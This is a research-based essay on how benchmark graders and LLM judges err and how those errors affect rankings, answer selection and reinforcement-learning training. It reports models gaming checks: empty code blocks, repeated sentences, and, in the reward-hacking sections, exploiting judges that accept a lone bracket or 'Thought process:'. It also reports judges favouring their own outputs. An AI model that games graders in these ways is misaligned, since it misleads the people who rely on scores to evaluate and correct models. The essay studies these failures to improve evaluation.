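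This may explain an odd result from La Malfa and colleagues. GPT-5.4 alone planned meetings well but failed almost all of the trips, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% of them. Gemini's score shows that the answer key is usable and that a model can follow the convention. GPT-5.4's low score on trips might reflect how it counted days more than how well it planned, but we can't tell from the success rates alone.

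In a benchmark of formal proofs, the formal statement of the theorem serves as the answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written formal statements for 50 of them, and AI wrote the other 18. These passed Epoch AI's initial review, but Epoch AI warns that they may still contain errors.

### Tests that check too little

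One of Vasileva's rules asked for an exact number of code blocks. In 82.4% of the passing answers, the models wrote empty blocks. Every passing answer from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did this. The paper's specification says the blocks must not be empty, so the grading program apparently did not enforce that requirement.

Another rule required a series of sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. In one test with seven sentences, Claude 4.7 Opus drafted the text, counted the words and revised it, but failed because two of its three mirrored pairs of sentences differed in length by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order. It used the same trick in 83.3% of its passes on this rule. The program graded both answers correctly, because the rule did not forbid repetition. But anyone who took this result as a measure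 of how well the models count words would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Vasileva also gave the models 444 tasks that no text could satisfy, such as using the word "telephone" without the letter e. No response passed, and the paper calls the programs "airtight". This is a good test because any pass would have proved that a program was wrong. But a response fails such a task as soon as it breaks one rule, so the test provides little evidence about the other checks. The programs that passed this test also accepted the empty code blocks.

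A weak test can even reward an AI agent for doing nothing. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund that the company's rules forbid. The booking database should stay as it is, so a program that checks only the database would pass an agent that never replied. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist to help benchmark builders avoid such faults. One simple precaution is to submit an empty answer to every task before testing any models, and to investigate every task where it passes.

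### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A program that compares final answers can work as intended and still give credit for bad mathematics. In early 2025, leading models were matching top human contestants in competitions that mark only a numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked models to write full proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the proofs. Seven of the 11 models scored less than 5%. The best, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, got 12.6 of 42 marks, or 30%.

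The olympiad problems were also harder than those in the numerical competitions, so the low scores don't show how many correct final answers had rested on bad reasoning. But the experts who noted the errors found that the models often skipped essential steps or called them trivial, and assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold. Guessing from a pattern doesn't prove the result, but it often produces the right number, and a program that checks only the number would accept it.

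One problem asked for all the positive whole numbers k that make a certain expression an integer. The solution is every even number. Alibaba's QwQ model reached that conclusion but then gave only 2 as its final answer. The experts gave all four of its attempts zero marks. A program that checks only the final answer would also have failed "2", but if the model had written "all even numbers", it would have given full credit to an argument that deserved none.

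Models have since become much better at writing proofs. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right in June 2026. A year earlier, most models could not reliably prove even one olympiad problem. The research-level problems came from a different test, First Proof, so the two results don't measure the improvement directly. Final-answer scoring may mislead less often if better models reach fewer correct answers by bad reasoning, but it still cannot show which correct answers were reached that way.

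### How do these errors differ from a judge's?

When a programmer finds a fault in a deterministic grader, they can correct it and rescore every stored answer. A language model judge is harder to correct because a new prompt may fix one error and cause others, and the supplier may change the model at any time.

Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution and had them mark the olympiad proofs. Human experts had given the proofs by OpenAI's o3-mini an average of 0.9 marks out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was much closer to the experts overall but favoured answers from OpenAI's models. The researchers could measure these biases but had no way to remove them from the judges.

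A larger benchmark makes the effect of a grader's random mistakes on the average score more predictable, but it doesn't correct an error the grader repeats. For example, if the grader rejects every answer given in degrees, a benchmark with ten times as many questions will still produce the wrong score, though it will measure that score more precisely.

Parsing errors, unrecognised answer forms and wrong answer keys mostly lower scores, while weak tests and final-answer matching raise them. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, since they affect different models. The bracket bug lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score especially sharply because of how the model formatted its answers, whereas FrontierMath's errors lowered every model's score and left the rankings much the same.

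Some repairs also take more work than others. If only the grading code was wrong, the old answers are still valid and a program can rescore them. If the question itself was wrong or ambiguous, every model has to answer the corrected version, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

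## What happens when rankings and training depend on a judge?

Developers use judges to rank models, to choose the best of several answers and to train new models. A ranking averages many verdicts, so some errors cancel out. When a judge chooses an answer, a single error can give a user a wrong answer. Training is the riskiest use because it reinforces whatever gets better verdicts, including behavior that exploits the judge's mistakes.

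### Do overall verdicts follow the marking scheme?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges follow their own marking schemes. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, on which a judge compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The judge scored each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

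overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

R² is the share of the variation in verdicts that the formula explains, and 1 − R² is the unexplained share. The paper also tried a more flexible formula, which included squares and products of the scores, and used whichever formula fit better.

| Judge | Unexplained share of the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
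| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

A judge could follow its instructions and still have a large unexplained share, because it was instructed to weight each criterion according to the task, while the formula applies the same weights to every task. DeepSeek's figures are also hard to interpret because the program often couldn't read DeepSeek's scores and recorded "no preference" instead. This happened with 8% to 40% of its scores, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini.

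The scores for different criteria also rose and fell together, with most correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges barely distinguished the criteria. But the models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much stronger model will probably score higher on almost every criterion.

Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the five criteria explained 74% of the variation in single verdicts but 99.8% of the variation in ratings. The judge followed its marking scheme no more closely, but each rating combines hundreds of verdicts, so departures from the scheme in opposite directions cancelled out. A near-perfect fit is also easy to get when a formula with five weights has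 to match only about a dozen models' ratings.

A ranking can therefore look certain even if nobody knows what it measures. The error bars show how much the ratings would change with a different sample of verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right. If a judge always rewards a confident tone, which isn't one of the criteria, the error bars will be narrow and the ranking will partly reflect tone. Feuer and colleagues call the unexplained part noise, but it may not be random, and a hidden preference would not average out. Their test had no known correct verdicts to compare against, so it can't show how wrong the rankings were.

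### How small a gap can a leaderboard show?

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much verdicts vary at random by giving four judges the same answers ten times. The judges ran on fixed versions at temperature zero, which should make their verdicts repeatable. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons on average. The figure was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku's may be too low if the cloud service sometimes returned a stored verdict. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in the ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

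These changes had little effect on Gemini's overall ranking, and its top five contained the same models in every run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed between more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Gemini was inconsistent when models had similar win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts, Llama 4 Maverick beat the baseline 39.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%. Gemini put them in the opposite order in four of its ten runs.

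The number of prompts limits precision more than the judge's inconsistency does. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking of ten models, Ayyagari could not separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs with 95% confidence. Six pairs would have remained unresolved even if the judge had not varied between runs.

Ayyagari concludes that Arena-Hard can't support a claim based on a gap of less than 3 percentage points in win rate, and that MT-Bench can't support one based on less than 0.2 points out of 10. A rough calculation for Arena-Hard gives a similar answer. If two models get different results against the baseline on a share d of n prompts, then:

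smallest gap ≈ 1.645 × √(d / n)

The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the higher-ranked model is really ahead. With 500 prompts and different results on 20% of them, the smallest detectable gap is 3.3 points. Eliminating Gemini's variation between runs would reduce it only to about 2.9 points. Detecting a 1-point gap would take about 5,400 prompts. These are gaps in measured scores, which a lenient judge makes smaller than the true gaps.

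Switching to another judge can make a much larger difference. The average MT-Bench score was 9.58 with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference almost ten times the smallest supportable gap. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to be better, mostly because its maker or a public leaderboard ranks it higher. With Gemini as the judge, the expected model won every run in 12 of the pairs, but it won every run with every judge in only 8. A length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, which may explain some of this disagreement.

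### Choosing the best of several answers

An AI system can often improve its accuracy by generating several answers and having a judge pick one. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) studies how much the result depends on when the judge may overrule the most common answer.

When a judge gives an answer one overall score, sound logic can make up for a false premise, and the score doesn't show that this has happened. For example, if the question asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup, an answer might say that Qatar was the host, that Qatar's capital is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The conclusion follows from the previous step, but that step is false because Qatar's capital is Doha.

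The researchers' rule starts from the majority answer. For factual questions, the judge's choice replaces it only if the retrieved documents contain that choice word for word and do not contain the majority answer. If they contain neither, the system can use a "repair", a new answer that a model works out separately, as long as the documents contain it. For arithmetic, the system uses a newly calculated answer that has passed a consistency check, or the majority answer if there is none.

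The judge was DeepSeek-R1 7B, and the answers came from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column shows the results of a final test on new questions, run after the researchers had fixed the rule.

| How the system chose | 500 arithmetic questions | 300 factual questions | 30 factual questions, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
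| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| New rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

When the judge could choose freely, it barely improved on the majority vote in the two large tests. In the final test, it got three questions right, compared with six for the majority vote and eight for the new rule. The rule overrode the majority eight times in that test, using the judge's choice four times and a repair four times. None of these overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

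Zhang and colleagues conclude that limiting what a judge may overrule takes far fewer resources than making the judge more accurate. The results suggest this but don't establish it. The rule that set this limit scored 1.4 points higher than the judge in arithmetic and 1.7 points higher on the 300 factual questions, and either difference could be due to chance. The rule could also return a repaired answer that was not among the original ones, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. In arithmetic, the rule ignored the judge's preference completely, so that gain came from solving the problems again.

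The rule might not even catch the Dubai error. A document about Qatar could easily mention Dubai, and the check would then accept it.

### Why does training find a judge's errors?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, an answer's influence depends on how its reward compares with the rewards for the other answers to the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

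Mishra and colleagues trained an auditor, a small model that poses as a customer and tries to make an airline's AI agent break company rules. An LLM judge helped decide whether the agent had changed a booking without the customer's confirmation. Human labellers had confirmed none of the judge's flags for this rule. During training with GRPO, the number of these flags rose from 133 to 302, but a program that looked for unconfirmed bookings, holds, changes and cancellations found none.

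The auditor earned rewards for finding violations, so the judge errors it exploited were false alarms. Its conversations also became longer during training, which gave the judge more to flag. But length alone doesn't explain the increase in false alarms, because conversations also reached the maximum length with DPO, another training method, without a similar increase. The judge's errors had little effect on the study's main result. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with fixed rules, the best auditors' total fell from 12 broken company rules to 11.

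A model can exploit a judge without any understanding of the judge's weaknesses. It only has to produce an answer that the judge wrongly rewards, and training does the rest. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of the judges accepted empty responses, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted which of these tricks a model would adopt first by calculating each one's exposure:

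exposure = how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

In all 12 main runs in which the model adopted a trick, the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs.

A judge with higher overall accuracy can be easier to exploit. In one comparison on hard problems, a trick fooled a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but fooled a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

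No model adopted a trick when it trained on easy problems. On a hard problem, an answer that uses a trick may be the only one of eight to be rewarded, and GRPO then gives it more than four times as much weight as it gives each rewarded answer when six of the eight are rewarded.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model before training, because it almost never produced them naturally. Their results therefore show which flaw a model is likely to exploit first, but don't measure how often exploitation occurs in practice. Exploitation can also occur without planted tricks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics with a small language model as its judge. The judge's scores rose sharply while the model's accuracy on test questions peaked early, even though the judge could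 see the correct answers.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Random errors mainly slow training down. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives that, in a simplified version of GRPO, they multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of two error rates, the share of correct answers the judge fails and the share of wrong answers it passes. They multiply the gap between two models' scores by the same factor. For the lenient judge that passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, the factor is 1 − 0.04 − 0.75 = 0.21.

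Now suppose the judge's mistakes are not random. It passes every wrong timetable that ends with "all the rules hold", and 75% of wrong timetables end that way before training. Its false acceptance rate is the same at the start, but a model can now earn a reward every time by adding that sentence. Once all the model's wrong answers end with it, the judge's false acceptance rate is 100%. A rate measured before training may therefore be far below the rate at the end.

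The difference between random and consistent errors matters for claims that training can tolerate an unreliable grader. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that it can, but its controlled experiments drew new random errors each time and did not model mistakes that a grader makes consistently. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim and attributes some of the earlier evidence to labels that were treated as wrong but were in fact right. It also objects that methods for correcting the errors assume they are independent and occur at known rates. LLM judges' errors are often not independent, since they cluster around particular kinds of answer.

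Errors can also persist without following a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". In one experiment, the grading program rewarded a fixed but arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After training, the program rewarded 83–85% of a model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised which mistakes were rewarded for each training question.

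When a judge's errors follow a pattern, they spread to new questions. In another experiment, the researchers made a judge so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about other former states whose capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked that reply, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

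Yue and Vance tested whether the 12 verdicts were the cause by taking a more lenient grader and changing only its verdicts on those 12 of the 750 training questions. The model refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The usual checks would have missed this loss, because the model's overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" replies were much the same as after training with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. A majority vote of five judges, set to be just as strict, still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers.

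## Can a judge be made reliable enough, and how would one check?

The best-supported ways to make a judge more reliable give it less to decide. Developers can ask it one narrow question at a time, give it a correct reference answer, or use programs to check whatever fixed rules can cover. Panels of judges help less because judges share many of their errors. A developer who knows a judge's error rates can also correct its average scores, but not its individual verdicts. Whether the judge is then reliable enough depends on its use. One that passes 10% of wrong answers may be fine for sorting drafts but not for certifying proofs.

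### Asking one question at a time

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, split a judge's work into five parts. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level problems about inequalities. Each asks for a short final answer, such as the largest constant for which an inequality holds, but the steps leading to it must also be sound. The researchers first had one general judge assess everything at once, and its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They then gave five judges one question each:

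- Is the final answer right?
- Does the solution draw a general conclusion from a few examples?
- Does it skip a step that needs justification?
- Does it round numbers where exact values matter?
- Does it contain arithmetic errors?

A solution counts as correct only if all five judges pass it. Sheng and colleagues measured each judge with F1, which combines precision (the share of items the judge assigns to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging to the class that the judge assigns to it).

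F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conclusions from examples | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Skipped steps | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Rounding | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The arithmetic judge was poor, despite the average F1 of 0.93. F1 doesn't count the items that a judge correctly leaves out of the class, so a lenient judge can score well. The arithmetic judge's figures imply that, out of 80 solutions, it found all but one of the 47 or 48 in the class but also included 22 of the 32 or 33 that did not belong. The class is almost certainly "no arithmetic error", because on the full benchmark this judge found arithmetic errors in only 6.8% of solutions. It therefore passed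 about two thirds of the solutions with bad arithmetic. A judge that passed all 80 would have had an F1 of about 0.75.

This judge already relies partly on a program, because a language model picks out the calculations and rewrites them as Python code, which a computer then runs. The computer is unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong, so when the judge misses an error, the model has probably left out a calculation or copied it incorrectly.

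The comparison with the general judge is also uneven, because the general judge had to give one verdict on the whole solution, while 0.93 is an average over five easier questions. If the five judges err independently, they would together pass about 91% of sound solutions, and they could still miss an error outside their five categories. Their verdicts greatly affect the scores. Grok 3 mini, a model from xAI, scored 71.5% for final answers alone but 6.0% when all five judges had to pass a solution.

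In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues give more direct evidence for splitting the work. They asked judges whether a response broke a particular rule, first with that rule alone and then with the same rule inside a larger set. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but found no violation when it was given all of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include that rule.

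The inconsistency almost always ran in this direction, and for every model tested it grew with the number of rules. Clearer rules and further training helped, but prompts that made the judge reason in a fixed structure did not reliably help. Liao and colleagues measured consistency, so their result doesn't establish that the stricter verdict is always right. Still, a judge that overlooks rules in a long list is a poor choice when breaking one rule is enough to fail. Asking about each rule separately avoids the problem but takes one model call per rule.

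### Letting programs decide first

Many of the questions in a marking scheme don't need a language model at all. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, needed to label thousands of model answers as correct or incorrect for a study of reasoning. They graded them in two stages:

1. A program extracts the final answer, tidies its format and compares it with the stored one. For school mathematics, for example, it takes the last number after the word "Answer" and removes any commas.
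2. If the two don't match, or the program can't tell, Llama 3 70B reads the question, the stored answer and the response, and decides.

The program settled most cases, so the judge's errors could affect only the remainder. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with more than 95% of them. That is a good result for a model from 2024, though with a sample of 100 the true agreement rate could be as low as about 89%. The paper also gives a conflicting final rule, under which an answer counts as correct only if both the program and the judge accept it. Under that rule, the judge could never correct the program's wrong rejections, which would defeat the purpose of the second stage.

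Having a judge review the answers a program rejects lowers the false rejection rate but raises the false acceptance rate. Suppose a program rejects every wrong answer but also rejects 14% of correct ones. A judge then reviews all the rejected answers and passes 96% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The false rejection rate drops from 14% to 0.6%, but the false acceptance rate rises from zero to 10% because the judge reviews every wrong answer.

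The reverse arrangement suits checks that are too lenient. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a design for AI agents in which fixed checks examine each result first and a judge reads only the results that pass. Suppose the checks pass every correct answer and reject 70% of wrong ones. If the same judge then reviews the answers that pass, the two steps together accept 3% of wrong answers and reject 4% of correct ones. The real false acceptance rate would probably be higher, because wrong answers that pass the checks are likely to be harder to spot.

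Afoud and Wu tested part of the design in a small pilot of 47 runs. The pilot used five questions that each required four linked searches. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, both did the work and judged it. The system corrected itself nine times, meaning it rejected an answer and then accepted a different one. Fixed checks prompted eight of these corrections, and the judge prompted one.

Those numbers are weak evidence of how good the judge was. The checks ran in three of the pilot's five set-ups and the judge in only one, and a third of each one's rejections led to a correction. The small model also never produced a complete but wrong answer, which is the kind of error a judge is supposed to catch. Larger models did produce such answers in informal trials, and the judge rejected some that had passed every fixed check. But a judge that reviewed the agent's plans rejected all five, repeatedly objecting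 that they did not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do.

In the pilot, the judge flagged that the agent had submitted a placeholder, "finish[...]", instead of an answer. All seven fixed checks had missed it, and the researchers added a check for it with only three lines of code. Afoud and Wu therefore advise running a judge while building a system and turning each fault it repeatedly flags into a fixed check. The judge is then needed only for questions about meaning, such as whether the evidence supports the answer.

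The advice also works for benchmarks. If a judge flagged the timetable A, D, B, C, C for listing talk C twice, the organiser could add a check for repeated talks to the script and no longer need a judge to catch that fault. Someone should first confirm the fault is real and run the new check on answers known to be correct, so that a false alarm doesn't become a permanent rule.

### Correcting the average score

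A developer who can't improve a judge may still be able to correct the scores it produces. The correction starts from the earlier formula for a system's observed pass rate, here called q, and solves it for p, the true share of correct answers:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

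If the lenient judge, which has a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25%, passes 85.5% of a system's answers, the system's corrected accuracy is 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies errors in the inputs, so an error of one percentage point in q moves the result by almost five. With 1,000 graded answers, chance alone gives q a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which becomes 10 points either way for p. An error in the judge's estimated true negative rate can matter as much. If that rate were actually 20% instead of 25%, the corrected figure would be 34%, and if it were 30%, the figure would be 60%. A developer who measured the rate on 100 wrong answers could easily be off by 5 points.

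The formula also assumes that the judge treats every system alike. For the system with unusually plausible errors, it would lower the score from 93.6% to 88.6%, although that system was right only 60% of the time.

Jain and colleagues, who studied feedback on student code, developed a more elaborate correction that uses many judges at once. It uses the 196 pass rates that 14 judges gave to 14 models to estimate 42 unknowns, which are each model's true share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the pass rates while staying close to the human labels available for some of the models.

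Without human labels, the largest error in a model's estimated share was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model reduced it to about that of the best voting rule, 2.8 points, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point error makes the method look better than it is. Only six models had human labels, so calibrating on five left one to test. The "maximum" error is therefore the error on a single model, averaged over the six ways of choosing it, whereas the voting rule's 2.8 points was the largest of six errors. The models were also fairly similar. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is a useful improvement but a smaller one than the comparison with 15.8 suggests.

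People spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five models, or about 2.4 minutes per item. Because little of the feedback was invalid, this came to about 36 minutes for each invalid item they found. Jain and colleagues suggest saving effort by labelling the items on which judges disagree, but that would miss the invalid feedback that all 14 judges passed.

### How to validate a judge

A developer needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of error on the task it will actually grade. The following procedure measures that:

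1. Collect answers to the real task from several systems, including the kind of system the judge will grade. Have two people label each answer independently, then settle their disagreements.
2. Set part of the labelled answers aside. Write the judge's prompt using the rest, and use the reserved part only for the final test.
3. Add planted errors by breaking one rule at a time in correct answers, as Ospanov and colleagues did with olympiad proofs. Leave any reassuring explanation in place.
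4. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate separately, with the number of answers behind each. Break them down by system and by type of error.
5. If the judge compares pairs, swap the order of the answers. Run every judge at least three times on the same material.
6. Repeat the test whenever the prompt, the judge model or the kind of answer changes.

Planting errors in correct answers provides enough wrong answers to test a judge. In the four-talk example, swapping C and D in the correct order A, D, C, B gives A, C, D, B, which breaks only the rule about slot 2. Swapping B and D in A, D, B, C gives A, B, D, C, which breaks only the rule that B may not come directly after A. A short script can produce many such cases for a larger timetable and confirm which rule each one breaks. Planted errors can't replace real ones, because a model's own mistakes may be more persuasive.

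Small tests can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If a judge catches all n wrong answers in a test, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for 30 wrong answers, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. It applies only to errors like the ones in the test, so a perfect result on blatant errors doesn't show how often the judge accepts subtler ones.

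Two published protocols overlap with this procedure. Norman and colleagues end their study of 21 judges with a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". Google issued guidance in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises it in three parts: check that scores are stable, compare them with human judgment, and use more than one judge.

| Check | Norman and colleagues | Google's guidance, according to Lagonsin |
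|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Two or more benchmarks, covering preference and correctness | Verdicts from human experts |
| Main measure | Kappa or a similar statistic | Agreement corrected for chance |
| Separate error rates | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Planted errors | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Swapped order | Required | Warns about the bias |
| Repeated runs | At least three | Several, with a measure of how much scores vary |
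| Several judges | Not required | One judge per criterion, and at least two models |

Both protocols reject plain agreement as the main measure, and Google's guidance warns that it can hide a judge's leniency. But the chance-corrected measures they prefer still combine false acceptances and false rejections in one number. A developer who wants to keep wrong proofs out of a benchmark needs the false acceptance rate by itself.

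If a judge gives the same verdict in more than 95% of repeated runs, Norman and colleagues recommend checking it for position bias before calling it reliable. Their limit for that bias is generous, since a judge could pick the first answer 59% of the time and still meet it. Testing on two benchmarks is better than testing on one, but it doesn't replace labels from the task itself, because some judges' ranks changed so much between benchmarks that their rank on a new task would be hard to predict. A developer should also test the judge with the reasoning settings it will use.

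Google's advice to give each criterion its own judge fits the evidence that judges overlook rules in long lists. According to Lagonsin, Google also suggests that tracking agreement between models can help teams notice when grading gets worse, without immediate human review. A sudden disagreement would be a good reason to investigate, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that grading is still reliable, because two models can make the same mistake. So people still need to label a fresh sample from time to time.

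### Which tasks still need a judge?

A judge is hard to avoid when people value a quality that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. A program can check that a travel article has fewer than 800 words and names a hotel in every town, but not that it is interesting. Nor can it check that a reply to an angry customer is tactful or that a horror story is suspenseful. Human opinion is the only standard for these qualities, and people disagree about them, so validation can reasonably show at most that a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

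Some tasks have right and wrong answers, but no program can recognise every right one. For example, advice to a student about a bug in their code can be plainly wrong, but good advice can take too many forms for a program to recognise them all. Proofs in ordinary language and arguments about what a statute requires raise similar difficulties. Experts can label such answers as right or wrong, so a developer can measure a judge's error rates and decide whether they are low enough.

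Many tasks combine rules with a judge. Afoud and Wu give the example of an AI agent that fixes a software bug. Tests can show that the fix makes a failing test pass and breaks nothing else that the tests cover. They can't show whether it solves the problem the user reported or merely satisfies the test, so the design uses a judge to decide that.

The organiser of the four talks could divide the work in the same way if she also wanted the day to build towards an exciting finish. The script would first reject the 20 orders that break a rule, and a judge would then choose among the remaining four. The judge might still make an odd choice, but it could not choose a timetable that puts C in slot 2.
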